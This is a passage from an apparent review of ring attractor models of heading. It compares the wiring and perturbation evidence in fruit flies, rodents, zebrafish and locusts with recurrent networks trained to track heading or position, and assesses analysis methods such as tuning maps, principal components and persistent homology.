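| PEN1 | Acetylcholine; excites | Receives EPG input in the bridge; excites displaced EPG neurons in the ellipsoid body | Turns the bump |
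| PEN2 | Acetylcholine; excites | Receives PEG input in the ellipsoid body and Δ7 input in the bridge; excites EPG neurons | Helps sustain the bump in darkness |
| PEG | Acetylcholine; excites | Receives EPG input in the bridge; excites PEN2 neurons in the ellipsoid body | Returns activity to the bump through PEN2 |
| Δ7 | Glutamate; inhibits EPG, probably inhibits PEN1 and PEG, may excite PEN2 | Receives EPG input across much of the bridge; connects to EPG, PEN, PEG and other Δ7 neurons | Stabilises the bump |
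| Ring neurons (type R4d) | GABA; inhibits | Receive visual input; inhibit EPG neurons and one another | Tie the bump to the visual scene |

The tracing confirmed the central loop, in which EPG neurons contact PEN1 neurons in the bridge and PEN1 neurons contact displaced EPG neurons in the ellipsoid body. Turner-Evans and colleagues also found that PEG neurons reach EPG neurons only through PEN2. Modellers had commonly assumed that PEG neurons excite EPG neurons directly, and Pisokas and colleagues included that connection in their fly circuit.

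The signs of the connections are less certain than the connections themselves, especially for Δ7 neurons, because glutamate can excite or inhibit a fly neuron. Earlier physiological work showed that Δ7 neurons inhibit EPG neurons. In the bridge, PEN1 neurons are quiet and PEN2 neurons are active where Δ7 neurons are active, which suggests that Δ7 neurons inhibit PEN1 and excite PEN2. But the RNA data showed no clear difference between the two types' glutamate receptors, and the question stayed open.

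Turner-Evans and colleagues traced only selected neurons. They could identify the partner cells for about 60 percent of the inputs in the bridge and ellipsoid body and about 40 percent of the outputs, and they could not see electrical synapses in their images. In 2021 Hulse and colleagues published a connectome of the central complex, which Mei and colleagues cite when they state that the fly turns its bump with shifter cells rather than by changing synaptic strengths.

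Neither connectome measures synaptic strength, which matters for understanding the visual input. To pull the bump to a particular place, ring neurons should inhibit that part of the ring less than the rest. Turner-Evans and colleagues found roughly the same number of ring-neuron synapses in every part they traced. However, showing the fly a stripe raised total EPG activity when EPG output was intact and lowered it when they blocked that output, which they took as a sign that inhibition dips at the position of the bump. The dip may lie in the strength of the synapses, or in a part of the ring they did not trace.

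### Which cells the bump needs

Turner-Evans and colleagues silenced several of these cell types in living flies. Blocking EPG output destroyed the bump, and activity instead rose around the whole ring whenever the fly turned and fell shortly afterwards. Together with the laser experiments, this is good evidence that the EPG neurons help generate the heading signal rather than just display it.

Δ7 neurons looked like the source of the long-range inhibition that ring attractor models require, and their activity peaked exactly opposite the EPG bump. Silencing them should have widened the bump or allowed several bumps to form. Surprisingly, a single bump of normal width remained, although it was lower and moved erratically. Other cells must therefore help keep the bump single, and ring neurons are likely candidates. This may also explain how Kim and colleagues could measure inhibition that looked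 flat even though Δ7 activity is strongest opposite the bump, since their laser experiments measured the combined effect of every inhibitory cell type.

Silencing PEN2 neurons almost abolished the bump in darkness, but it reappeared and followed the fly when a stripe was visible. Researchers disagree about whether compass (EPG) neurons sustain the bump themselves or need a loop through other cells. EPG neurons excite one another directly, and they also receive excitation back through PEN1 and through the chain from PEG to PEN2. The silencing result suggests that the direct connections are not enough to sustain the bump in darkness.

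Normal flies each chose their own direction relative to the stripe and kept to it. When EPG or Δ7 neurons were silenced, or the visual pathway to the ring neurons was blocked, all the flies kept the stripe in front of them. They could still see and steer but could no longer hold an arbitrary course.

### Rodents

Theorists developed the ring attractor to explain head-direction cells in rodents, but rodent circuits are known in much less detail than the fly's. Taube, Muller and Ranck described these cells in 1990 after recording from freely moving rats in the postsubiculum, a region next to the hippocampus. Visual landmarks anchor the cells' signal, but it persists in darkness, where the animal's own movements update it.

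The cells also change their tuning together when an animal moves to a different setting, as Noorman and colleagues point out. Peyrache and colleagues reported in 2015 that the cells' activity stays coordinated during sleep. A sleeping animal neither sees its surroundings nor turns its head, so this coordination probably comes from connections within the brain. In 2019 Chaudhuri and colleagues represented the firing rates of many cells in the mouse thalamus at each moment as a point in a space with one dimension per cell, and found that the points formed a ring.

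Any of the ring attractor designs in the previous section would produce all of this. Disturbing the head-direction system makes rats worse at tracking their position from their own movements, which shows that they use the signal but not how they generate it. Turner-Evans and colleagues note that the cells are spread over many brain regions and that researchers have not yet sorted them well into types. This makes silencing one type at a time, as they did in the fly, difficult.

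No synapse-level wiring diagram confirms the ring attractor in rodents. Noorman and colleagues noted this gap in 2024, and *Convergent evolution of mechanisms for spatial navigation* (2026), a Bernstein Network press release about the work of Mei and colleagues, still referred to vertebrates in which identifying the wiring is "currently not feasible".

In the newest rodent evidence, from 2025, Taube and colleagues classified head-direction cells in brainstem nuclei by their responses to turning. Some fire faster during turns in one direction and do not respond to turns in the other, while others fire faster during any turn. Mei and colleagues identify cells that respond equally to turns in both directions as likely members of a compass ring, and conclude that rats have a multi-ring shifter circuit. This is a reasonable interpretation of the tuning, but nobody has shown that the cells connect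 as such a circuit requires.

### Hidden rings in the zebrafish

In zebrafish larvae, heading cells lie in the front part of the hindbrain, roughly in the order of their preferred headings. When Petrucco and colleagues described these cells in 2023, the cells appeared to form a single ring, which would fit Zhang's design, as it has no separate shifter cells. Mei and colleagues reanalysed those recordings, using data from 27 fish, and concluded that one compass ring and two shifter rings share the same tissue.

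They separated the rings by fitting the activity $a$ of each cell with a simple equation:

$$a = \beta_{|\omega|}\,|\omega| + \beta_\omega\,\omega + \beta_\theta\cos\Delta\theta + c_0 + \varepsilon$$

Here $\omega$ is the turning velocity, positive for counterclockwise turns, and $\Delta\theta$ is the difference between the current heading and the cell's preferred heading. The constant $c_0$ is the baseline activity and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The coefficient $\beta_{|\omega|}$ measures how much the cell responds to turning in either direction, and $\beta_\omega$ measures its preference for one direction. Cells with a significantly positive $\beta_\omega$ went into the counterclockwise ring, those with a significantly negative $\beta_\omega$ into the clockwise ring, and the rest into the compass ring.

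Mei and colleagues first tested the method on the fly compass, where anatomy gives the correct assignments. They hid the cell-type labels in recordings from 14 flies, then compared the method's assignments with the true types. On average, 79 percent of assignments to the clockwise ring and 82 percent of those to the counterclockwise ring were correct, compared with 25 percent by chance. For the compass ring, the figure was 70 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. The lower score makes sense because the method assigns a shifter to the compass ring by default if its preference is too weak or noisy to reach significance.

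In the fish, the method assigned 33.7 percent of heading cells to the clockwise ring and 33.1 percent to the counterclockwise ring. A shifter network needs this balance, whereas Zhang's original design would leave both groups almost empty. Clockwise cells lay on average 23 micrometres further to the right than counterclockwise cells, although this varied considerably between fish.

In the fly, compass and shifter neurons occupy separate structures, and their bumps move apart during fast turns. The three rings in the fish had been easier to miss. Mei and colleagues proved that the bumps of all three rings can stay exactly aligned as they move, so they look like a single bump. The fish recordings were consistent with this, since the combined bump grew taller but not wider during turns.

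The evidence for the compass mechanism is much weaker in zebrafish than in fruit flies, although the press release announced that the two "share the same internal compass mechanism". The fish could move only their tails, so the experimenters had to estimate turning velocity from tail movements. Signals from neighbouring cells that do not encode heading may have leaked into the recordings and given some heading cells a false turning preference. Only neurons that release GABA carried the fluorescent indicator, so the recordings would have missed any excitatory heading cells.

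The model by Mei and colleagues predicts that the strongest connections between the two shifter rings join cells whose preferred headings are slightly less than 180 degrees apart, while the strongest connections to the compass ring join cells exactly 180 degrees apart. Mei and colleagues made no new perturbations or wiring measurements, but future experiments could test this prediction.

### Flies and locusts

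The wiring differs even among insects. Pisokas and colleagues compared the fruit fly with the desert locust, which has counterparts of the same main cell types. The locust's ellipsoid body is a crescent with two separate ends, and its bridge has 16 segments, while the fly's has 18. The locust's circuit still forms a closed ring because EPG neurons in the middle of the bridge send branches across the border between two segments.

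PEN neurons shift the signal by only half as much in the locust as in the fly, so the locust's PEN neurons excite the EPG neurons that excited them as well as neighbouring ones. The fly's PEN neurons lack this return connection in this reconstruction. In the fly, each Δ7 neuron inhibits all the others, whereas in the locust it inhibits only distant ones. Pisokas and colleagues attribute the fly circuit's faster response to its pattern of inhibition, and the locust circuit's tolerance of noise to its return connections. Monarch butterflies, sweat bees and two species of dung beetle have Δ7 neurons like the locust's, so the fly is the exception among these insects.

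Pisokas and colleagues derived the fly and locust circuits from the shapes of neurons, assuming synapses where branches overlap. The same method had misplaced the PEG connection in the fly. Modellers also disagree about the locust's activity pattern. Pisokas and colleagues simulated two bumps along the bridge, as in the fly, whereas *A computational model for angular velocity integration in a locust heading circuit* assumes one. Anyone using an insect's compass as a reference answer therefore has to specify the species.

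### The evidence compared

In the table below, "established" means direct measurements support the main claims, "partial" means the measurements are incomplete or indirect, and "unknown" means the experiments described here do not settle the matter.

| Species | Activity | Wiring | Sign of connections | Gain | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | Established | Established for chemical synapses; electrical synapses unknown | Partial: clear for most cell types, open for Δ7 onto PEN2 | Unknown | Established that EPG neurons sustain the bump and PEN neurons can move it |
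| Rat and mouse | Established | Unknown at the level of synapses | Unknown between individual heading cells | Unknown | Partial: disturbing the system impairs navigation but does not identify the mechanism |
| Zebrafish | Established for the bump; partial for the shifter rings | Partial: heading cells connect to cells with roughly opposite preferences | Partial: recordings covered only inhibitory cells | Unknown | Unknown for the shifter rings |
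| Desert locust | Partial: recordings show an ordered map of headings | Partial: inferred mainly from the shapes of neurons | Unknown: models assume the signs | Unknown | Unknown |

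## What networks develop when trained to track heading

Cueva and colleagues gave their 100-unit network no information about flies and compared it with the compass circuits of flies and rodents only after training. Researchers had often compared the activity of artificial and biological networks, but as far as Cueva and colleagues knew, nobody had compared the networks' wiring in this way.

Each simulated trial lasted 500 steps of 25 milliseconds, or 12.5 seconds. At each step, the simulated agent's turning speed was 80 percent of its previous value plus a random amount, so turns built up and faded smoothly. The average turning speed was about 100 degrees per second, which roughly matches flies and rats. An agent that turned one way at that speed for a whole trial would complete about three and a half circles, so the network had to track headings that wrap around. Two training algorithms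 gave similar results.

### Compass units and shifter units

After training, 12 of the 100 units were silent. Cueva and colleagues plotted the activity of the other 88 against heading and turning speed, and the units fell into recognisable classes. Compass units responded to heading but hardly to turning speed. Shifter units responded to both, with one class firing more during clockwise turns and another during counterclockwise turns. Within each class, the preferred headings covered the circle roughly evenly.

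Random wiring alone can give units some tuning, so Cueva and colleagues also examined the network before training. Its units showed no pronounced joint tuning to heading and turning speed, which means training produced the classes.

Some finer details of the networks matched recordings from animals. During a clockwise turn, the units' preferred headings shifted slightly clockwise, as they do in rodent head-direction cells. Cueva and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from the rat thalamus and found cells that, like the networks' compass units, were tuned to heading but not to turning speed.

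To examine the wiring, Cueva and colleagues sorted the units by class and then by preferred heading. Compass units excited other compass units with similar preferred headings and inhibited the rest. Clockwise shifters excited compass units with preferred headings clockwise of their own and inhibited those on the other side, and counterclockwise shifters did the reverse. Offset connections like these also turn the bump in the models by Skaggs and colleagues and, through the PEN neurons, in the fly. The two shifter classes also connected to each other in a regular pattern, which Cueva and colleagues offered as a prediction for future wiring studies.

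### What happened when they cut connections

The tuning and wiring suggested that compass units store the heading and shifter units update it. To test this, Cueva and colleagues temporarily set all outgoing connections from one class of units to zero.

| Agent | Output removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Still | Compass units | The bumps in all three classes disappeared, diffuse activity replaced them, and the network lost its heading |
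| Still | Clockwise shifters | All three bumps rotated counterclockwise, and so did the reported heading |
| Still | Counterclockwise shifters | The bumps rotated clockwise |
| Still | Both shifter classes | The compass units kept a stable bump |
| Turning | Clockwise shifters | Clockwise rotation was much weaker, and counterclockwise rotation was too fast |
| Turning | Counterclockwise shifters | Counterclockwise rotation was much weaker, and clockwise rotation was too fast |

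When the compass units' connections were restored, a bump formed again without outside input, so the recurrent connections can create a bump as well as preserve one.

The cosine ring described earlier explains why removing one shifter class impairs tracking of turns in one direction and exaggerates turns in the other. In that model, the counterclockwise ring pushes the bump with strength $1+v$ and the clockwise ring pushes it back with strength $1-v$, so the net push is $2v$. Removing the clockwise ring leaves a push of $1+v$. During a counterclockwise turn with $v = 0.5$, the net push rises from 1 to 1.5, and the bump moves 50 percent too fast. During a clockwise turn with $v = -0.5$, the net push changes from $-1$ to $+0.5$, and the bump moves the wrong way at half the correct speed. These numbers are only approximate for the trained network, which is not an exact cosine ring.

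Removing both shifter classes was the most informative test because it distinguishes between two of the rival designs. The bump should survive in the model by Skaggs and colleagues and disappear in the feedback-loop model of the fly. The trained network kept its bump, as the Skaggs model should. The fly may behave differently, since its bump almost disappeared in darkness without PEN2 neurons, which have no separate counterpart in the trained network.

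### Slow and fast turning in training

Cueva and colleagues also trained networks on slower and faster turns. Networks trained on slow turns developed more compass units, while those trained on fast turns developed more units that responded to both heading and turning speed. They suggested that it is worth devoting more units to stability when heading changes slowly, but that a network needs more units that can move the bump when heading changes quickly.

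The cosine ring gives a reason to expect this, since weak shifters limit how fast a turn it can follow. A network that often has to follow faster turns needs stronger shifters, more of them, or both.

This result makes it harder to use the compass as a reference answer. Two networks with the same architecture and task can contain different proportions of compass and shifter units only because their simulated agents turned at different speeds. With enough fast turning, a network might even approach the two-ring design of Hahnloser and colleagues, in which every unit responds to both heading and turning direction. A tool that found few compass units in such a network could be right, even though its findings would not match the fly's circuit. Cueva and colleagues suggested that differences in turning behaviour might also help explain why heading systems vary between species.

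### How much the match with the fly can support

Cueva and colleagues acknowledged that their network's shifters connect more broadly than the fly's one-to-one projections, and that no experiment had observed the inhibition these shifters send behind the moving bump. The laser experiments of Kim and colleagues agree with the pattern of local excitation and distant inhibition, but Cueva and colleagues cautioned that those experiments measured net effects rather than direct connections. Most of the comparisons were qualitative because there was little biological data.

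The signs of the connections also differ. A compass unit in the trained network excites some units and inhibits others, because training does not restrict a unit to one kind of output. The fly uses at least three cell types for this. EPG neurons excite, while Δ7 neurons and ring neurons inhibit. The two circuits perform the same functions and their shifter offsets have the same direction, but they divide the functions among cells differently.

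This evidence supports Cueva and colleagues' claim that training on a task can reproduce important features of a biological circuit. It does not show that their analysis methods are reliable, because they assumed the methods worked and used the biology to judge the network. The biology also guided the analysis. Researchers already knew of cells tuned to heading alone and cells tuned to both heading and turning, so these were natural classes to look for. The sorted wiring plots depended on the same classes.

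The lesions partly test the classification, because their results could have contradicted it. For example, if the bump had vanished when both shifter classes were cut off, that would have refuted the idea that compass units hold the heading by themselves. But each lesion removed the output of a whole class that Cueva and colleagues had already defined. A stricter test would compare these lesions with lesions of equally large groups chosen at random or by some other property of the units.

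### Learning the same wiring from vision

Cueva and colleagues used training algorithms that adjust every weight according to the error of the whole network, information that a fly's synapses presumably don't have. In *Learning accurate path integration in ring attractor models*, Vafidis, Owald and colleagues (2022) asked whether a rule that uses only information available at each synapse could tune a compass. Their model has 60 heading cells and 60 rotation cells, with one group of rotation cells for left turns and another for right turns. They fixed this layout and the connections from heading cells to rotation cells in advance. Learning changed only the connections among heading cells and from rotation cells to heading cells.

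Vision acts as the teacher. Each heading cell has one compartment that receives visual input and another that receives input from the rest of the network. The synapse from a given cell changes by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,\big[f(V^a) - f(pV^d)\big]\,P$$

Here $V^a$ is the voltage in the visually driven compartment and $V^d$ is the voltage in the other compartment. The function $f$ converts voltage into a firing rate, $p$ is a constant, $P$ is the effect of the incoming signal, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Active synapses strengthen when vision makes the cell fire more than the network's input predicts, and weaken when the prediction is too high. Once the prediction matches the visually driven firing, the network can supply the heading without vision.

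The trained model moved its bump at almost exactly the right speed for all turns slower than 500 degrees per second, which covers the range of fly turning speeds. Vafidis and colleagues ran 1,000 one-minute trials in darkness, and most errors at the end were smaller than 60 degrees. Real flies are much less accurate, but the model's accuracy came closer to theirs when Vafidis and colleagues added noise and uneven weights. Its learned connections closely resembled the fly's. It also reproduced the results of experiments in which a laser moved the fly's bump to a new position.

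Given heading and rotation cells, the model of Vafidis and colleagues learns a fly-like pattern of weights through a very different process from the one Cueva and colleagues used. Because the cells were supplied, this result cannot show that such classes emerge from the task, but it makes it less likely that the similar wiring in Cueva and colleagues' network was a quirk of their training algorithm. The model also predicts that young flies adjust these synapses. Experiments have found no sign of such plasticity in mature flies, and nobody had looked for it in young ones.

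### An objection from grid cells

The most detailed criticism of studies like that of Cueva and colleagues concerns a different kind of cell, the grid cell. Grid cells are found in the entorhinal cortex of mammals, and each fires whenever the animal stands on any of a set of points that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Many researchers think grid cells help with path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its own movements, the two-dimensional equivalent of adding up turns. Several groups trained networks on path integration, found units that looked like grid cells, and concluded that the task gives rise to them.

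Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, argued that the modellers' choices produced these units. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, the nonlinearity, the training algorithm and how the network had to report its position. Most networks learned to locate the agent to within 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres wide. Few developed anything like grid cells, even though the researchers counted a network as a possible success if a single unit passed the threshold and concentrated their search on settings similar to those that had produced grid cells before.

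Whether grid cells appeared depended on the form of the output. They did not develop in networks that output plain coordinates, or in networks that represented position with a set of bell-shaped bumps, each covering one part of the arena. Grid cells appeared reliably only when each bump also had a ring of inhibition around it. The ring gives the target a length scale, because positions a certain distance apart have opposing outputs. A network can produce these outputs efficiently with patterns that repeat at a matching spacing. As expected, the width of the target bumps set the spacing of the grid. The modellers had intended these outputs to represent place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location, but real place cells have no inhibitory surround. Their firing fields also differ in width, and many fire in several locations. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the targets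 this variety, the networks still tracked position well, but the grid cells disappeared.

Even with suitable targets, the outcome could depend on the random starting weights. In a search of 1,086 runs with a target closely related to the successful one, only one run produced grid-like units as regular as those from the successful target. Two other runs with the same settings but different random starts did not.

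Schaeffer and colleagues concluded from this that several training objectives can lead to the same solution, so a network's resemblance to the brain does not show what the brain is optimising. They also concluded that a single objective can have several solutions, so a network trained on the right task may not learn the one the brain uses.

### The replies

In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) defended the link between path integration and grid cells. They trained three different architectures and got the same results in each. With broad output bumps, the networks developed square grids. Adding an inhibitory surround produced irregular patterns, and then also requiring firing rates or weights to be non-negative produced hexagonal grids. Sorscher and colleagues regard these requirements as simple and biologically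 plausible, and their theory explains why each has its effect.

Both sides agree that the inhibitory surround matters, but disagree about whether it is a reasonable assumption or builds in the answer. In an exchange that began before the 2023 theory paper appeared, Sorscher's group replied that the criticism concerned fine-tuning and that their theory had already predicted its findings. They also said that the results were robust to the width of the bumps and that suitable settings could produce a regular grid without the surround. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that the robustness test had covered only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. Between 8 and 20 centimetres, grid cells appeared at some widths and not at others. The grids without a surround depended on a high rate of dropout, a technique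 that randomly switches off units during training. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout rate, the grids disappeared, although the networks tracked position as well as before.

Three years later, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) reviewed the dispute in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* They do not consider sensitivity to parameters fatal, since the brain could use the parameters that work, but they see the unrealistic outputs as a more serious problem. They also point out that adding path integration to the task aligns the grid patterns of different units. Networks that only have to encode position efficiently can develop hexagonal patterns, but these fall into two orientations 30 degrees apart, which does not happen in the brain. Later models also developed aligned grid cells with other training objectives, so the result no longer depends on one target.

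Grid-like tuning alone is weak evidence of what a network does. One of the three architectures that Sorscher and colleagues trained has this tuning but does not path-integrate. *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) reports a similar result in a model based on predictive coding, a theory in which neurons learn by correcting their predictions. Grid cells still emerged after the researchers removed the model's velocity input, which left it unable to track its position.

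### Whether the objection applies to heading

Cueva and colleagues trained their network to report the sine and cosine of its heading. This target contains no bumps, no inhibitory surround and no compass or shifter units, so the modellers built in the answer less directly than in the grid-cell studies. But the target is a circle. Each output is a weighted sum of the firing rates, so in any accurate network the two sums trace a circle as the agent turns, whatever the mechanism. A circular arrangement in the network's activity is therefore weaker evidence for a ring attractor than it looks.

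Schaeffer and colleagues expect networks and brains to share the abstract variables that a task requires, and a heading that wraps around is one of these. They would not generally expect individual units to match individual neurons unless the task leaves almost no freedom in how to solve it. By this standard, the closed loop of states is the least surprising part of the result, and the division into compass and shifter units is the most surprising. The division is also the part that changed when Cueva and colleagues changed the turning speeds.

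The task does not require the loop to be regular. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* reports that networks trained on shuffled fly wiring succeeded at a related task, storing a heading, with a distorted loop that a mathematical test of shape did not classify as a ring.

A two-ring network can track heading without compass units, so the compass units in this network reflect how it was trained, but it is uncertain how generally they develop. The firing penalty and the non-negative firing rates may both have encouraged localised bumps. A large search like that of Schaeffer and colleagues, over different outputs, nonlinearities and penalties, would show how often heading networks develop the fly's classes of cells.

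### When the familiar cells do a different job

Networks trained on path integration also show how biological labels can mislead. In the standard model, grid cells work like a two-dimensional version of the fly compass. Other cells, tuned to both position and direction of movement, push a bump of activity across a sheet of grid cells. Brain recordings support this model, since the estimated connections between the two cell types have the required offset. Someone who found grid-like units in a trained network might therefore reasonably conclude that they track its position.

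Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, removed units from a trained network and found that its path integration depended on units resembling band cells, which fire in parallel stripes across the floor. The units that looked most like grid cells were not crucial.

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, traced how information flows through such a network. They classified units by where in the arena they fired, removed connections between the classes, and analysed each class as a possible attractor. The agent's velocity went first to the band cells. Band cells and grid cells then together tracked the agent's position, and the grid cells passed it to the output.

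Dorrell and Whittington explain the mechanism as two separate one-dimensional problems. One group of band cells tracks movement along one direction, and another group tracks movement along a second. Each group is an ordinary ring attractor, in which the bump goes once round the ring each time the agent travels a fixed distance. The network then combines the two into grid-like patterns because its training target rewards them. These ring attractors developed in a network that nobody trained to track heading, which suggests that they are a common solution for adding up movement along one dimension. They were in the band cells rather than in the cells where the biology suggested looking.

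Researchers disagree about whether the brain also uses this mechanism. Chu and colleagues propose a new model of the brain based on it, in which band cells track movement and provide input to the grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington think the brain and these trained networks probably use fundamentally different mechanisms, and regard the discrepancy as an open question. Connection estimates from the brain favour Dorrell and Whittington's position, but if Chu and colleagues are right, the standard biological model is incomplete. Either way, a tool that correctly identified the band cells as the integrator in these networks would fail a test based on the standard model.

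Schøyen et al. and Chu et al. could discover this because they removed units or connections instead of relying on tuning. Chu et al. also used knowledge from neuroscience to sort the units into classes, then tested those classes and found different roles for them. This prior knowledge did not prevent them from finding an unexpected mechanism.

### Many ways to protect a circular memory

*Overcoming sensory-memory interference in working memory circuits* (Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that must remember an angle without updating it. The networks were trained to remember the direction of a cue during a delay while ignoring a distractor shown in that delay. An ordinary ring attractor does this badly because the distractor reaches the same units through the same connections as the cue and pulls the activity bump away from the remembered direction.

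Zahorodnii and colleagues built four networks by hand, each of which protects a ring attractor in its own way:

- In the first, a layer of gate units passes the cue to the ring, and activity in the ring then shuts the gate.
- The second has recurrent connections so strong that later input can barely move the bump.
- In the third, each unit has one preferred direction for incoming signals and another, unrelated one within the ring, so the distractor's effects are spread around the ring and largely cancel.
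- The fourth works similarly, except that slightly fewer than half of the units receive input from exactly the opposite direction, while the rest receive it normally.

All four performed about as well as trained networks. Zahorodnii and colleagues also showed that the strategies can be blended in any proportion, so they describe the space of solutions as infinite. Training may produce much less variety than recurrent networks are capable of. The 20 networks they trained with distractors all relied on similar changes in tuning, combined with fairly strong recurrent connections. On average, the changes in tuning reduced the effective strength of the input to about 6 percent of its original value, although the weights stayed constant.

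The trained networks most resembled the third design, in which preferred directions shift by varying amounts. In recordings from a motion-processing area of monkey visual cortex, neurons tended either to keep their preferred direction after the cue disappeared or to reverse it, and the activity best matched a combination of the first and fourth designs. The monkeys and the networks therefore seem to protect the same kind of memory in different ways, even though a ring attractor could plausibly describe both.

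This task involves no turning, and the heading network of Cueva and colleagues was never given a distractor, so the result does not show that heading networks use equally varied mechanisms. It does expose a weakness in a method that both studies used: sorting units by their preferred direction and then looking for a ring in the wiring. In the trained memory networks, most units changed their preferred direction between the cue and the end of the delay. When Zahorodnii and colleagues sorted the units by their tuning at the end of the delay, the recurrent connections closely resembled a ring attractor with cosine weights, but the pattern was weaker when they sorted the units by their tuning during the cue.

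## What recorded activity can and cannot reveal

Researchers can apply many analysis methods to recorded activity alone, without examining a network's weights or disturbing its units. To judge these methods, it helps to compare two networks whose activity looks almost the same although only one of them stores a heading. The first is the cosine ring attractor described earlier. The second is a relay, whose units have no connections to one another. An outside signal supplies the current heading $\theta(t)$ at every moment, and each unit follows

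$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + A\cos(\theta_i - \theta(t))$$

While the agent faces one way, each unit in the relay settles at $A\cos(\theta_i-\theta)$, so the relay's bump is identical to the ring attractor's. While the agent turns at a steady speed $\omega$, the relay's bump trails the true heading by $\arctan(\omega\tau)$. With $\tau = 100$ milliseconds and a turn of 100 degrees per second, the bump trails by about 10 degrees and its peak is 1.5 percent lower than at rest. A method can establish that a network contains a ring attractor only if it gives different results for these two networks.

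### Joint tuning to heading and turning speed

A tuning analysis needs each unit's activity and the agent's heading and turning speed at the same moments. The researcher sorts the moments into bins by heading and turning speed and averages each unit's activity in each bin. The resulting map for each unit shows the combinations of heading and turning speed at which it is most active.

A common measure of heading tuning is the mean vector length. Each heading gets an arrow that points in its direction and is as long as the unit's average activity at that heading. The score is the length of the arrows' sum divided by the total activity. It ranges from 0 for a unit that is equally active at all headings to 1 for a unit that is active at only one. A unit whose firing rate follows $1 + \cos\theta$ scores 0.5, and one whose rate follows only the positive half of a cosine scores 0.79. *CANNs* (He,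 Tuerhong and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software toolkit for studying ring attractors and similar networks, required a score above 0.5 when selecting head-direction cells from a recording of the entorhinal cortex. A broadly tuned unit could just miss such a cutoff even if its activity depended only on heading.

For a ring attractor, the maps should show compass units, shifter units or both, depending on which rival design the network uses. Tuning can therefore help narrow down the design once other evidence has established that an attractor exists.

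Recorded activity cannot supply that other evidence. The relay's units have evenly spread preferred headings, like compass units. If some of them also receive the turning signal $v$, which scales their heading input by $1+v$ or $1-v$, they look like shifters, although they do not move the bump. The relay's preferred headings also appear to shift in the direction of the turn, as Cueva and colleagues found in their trained network. This happens because the relay's bump trails the true heading, so each unit is most active slightly after the agent has passed that unit's preferred heading.

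### Principal components

Principal component analysis treats the activity of all $N$ units at one moment as a point in $N$-dimensional space. It returns perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the points vary along them, from most to least. Researchers usually plot the points along the first two or three directions and look at the shape.

For the cosine ring, the first two components contain all the variation, and the points form a circle. He et al. obtained a closed loop this way from a simulated ring attractor with 512 neurons.

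The number of principal components is a poor guide to the number of variables a network stores. If each unit's rate follows the positive half of a cosine, the first two components contain 84 percent of the variance and the next two contain 15 percent. This bump of activity combines a wave with one peak around the ring, a wave with two peaks and some smaller waves, and each wave takes up two dimensions. Someone who counted four important components might look for four stored variables, but the network stores only the heading. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) makes the same distinction for recordings from the mouse thalamus, where the activity lies on a loop with one intrinsic dimension but may occupy many dimensions of the surrounding space.

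A relay with the same firing rates produces the same components and the same loop.

### Persistent homology

Persistent homology is a way to find holes in the same cloud of points. The researcher chooses a distance $\epsilon$, joins every pair of points closer together than $\epsilon$, and fills in every triangle whose three corners are all joined, then repeats this for larger and larger values of $\epsilon$. Once neighbouring points join up into a ring, they enclose a hole, which lasts until triangles cover it. The output is one bar for each hole, running from the value of $\epsilon$ at which the hole appears to the value at which it closes.

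For example, if 36 points are spaced 10 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.17 apart, so the loop appears at $\epsilon = 0.17$. It closes at $\epsilon = 1.73$, when triangles become large enough to contain the centre of the circle. Random scatter also produces small holes, but they usually close soon after they appear.

A ring attractor should give one connected piece, one long bar for a loop and no enclosed cavity. The loop does not have to be flat or perfectly round, which is an advantage over looking at two principal components. However, a badly distorted loop may not register as a ring, as in the networks with shuffled fly wiring. The agent also has to visit enough headings. If its headings left a 90-degree gap, the loop in the example would appear only at $\epsilon = 1.41$, and its bar would be much shorter. With a gap of 120 degrees or more, there would be no bar,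 even if the network could represent the missing headings.

Uneven sampling and correlated firing can also produce long bars, so He and colleagues compare the result with shuffled data. They shift each neuron's recording in time by a different amount and repeat the whole analysis. The shifts preserve each neuron's own pattern of activity but destroy its coordination with the others. With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, which limits how strong the conclusion can be.

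In the entorhinal recording, one loop dominated. He et al. used it to assign an angle to each moment, then chose a starting point and direction of rotation to match these angles to the animal's heading. The average error was about 24 degrees, compared with an expected 90 degrees for unrelated angles. This is a good result, given that they found the angles without using the heading. The loop itself is unsurprising, because they had selected the cells for their heading tuning.

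The shuffle rules out loops that come from the activity of individual units alone, but not loops that come from a shared input, so the relay and the ring attractor both pass this test.

### Removing the heading input

Tuning maps, principal components and persistent homology do not depend on the order of the recorded time steps. Shuffling the steps would leave the results unchanged, as long as each step's activity stayed paired with its heading. These methods can show which states a network visits, but not what moves it from one state to the next.

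Khona and Fiete (2021) list the main predictions of attractor models in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*. A network's states should lie on or near a much smaller set of states, and the network should quickly return to that set after a disturbance. The set should also remain the same across conditions, including after the removal of tuned input, which favours some headings over others. Khona and Fiete explain that the first two predictions are necessary but not sufficient, because an outside signal can produce both effects. In the relay, for example, the heading signal restores the units within a few time constants after noise disturbs them.

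The third prediction distinguishes the two networks. When the heading signal stops, the ring attractor's bump remains, while the relay's bump shrinks to 37 percent of its height after 100 milliseconds and to less than 1 percent after half a second.

In this test, the researcher has to measure the height of the bump as well as its position, because in a relay without noise the bump stays at the last heading while it fades. The researcher also has to leave untuned input on, because some ring attractors, including the small rings of Noorman and colleagues, would lose their bump without it.

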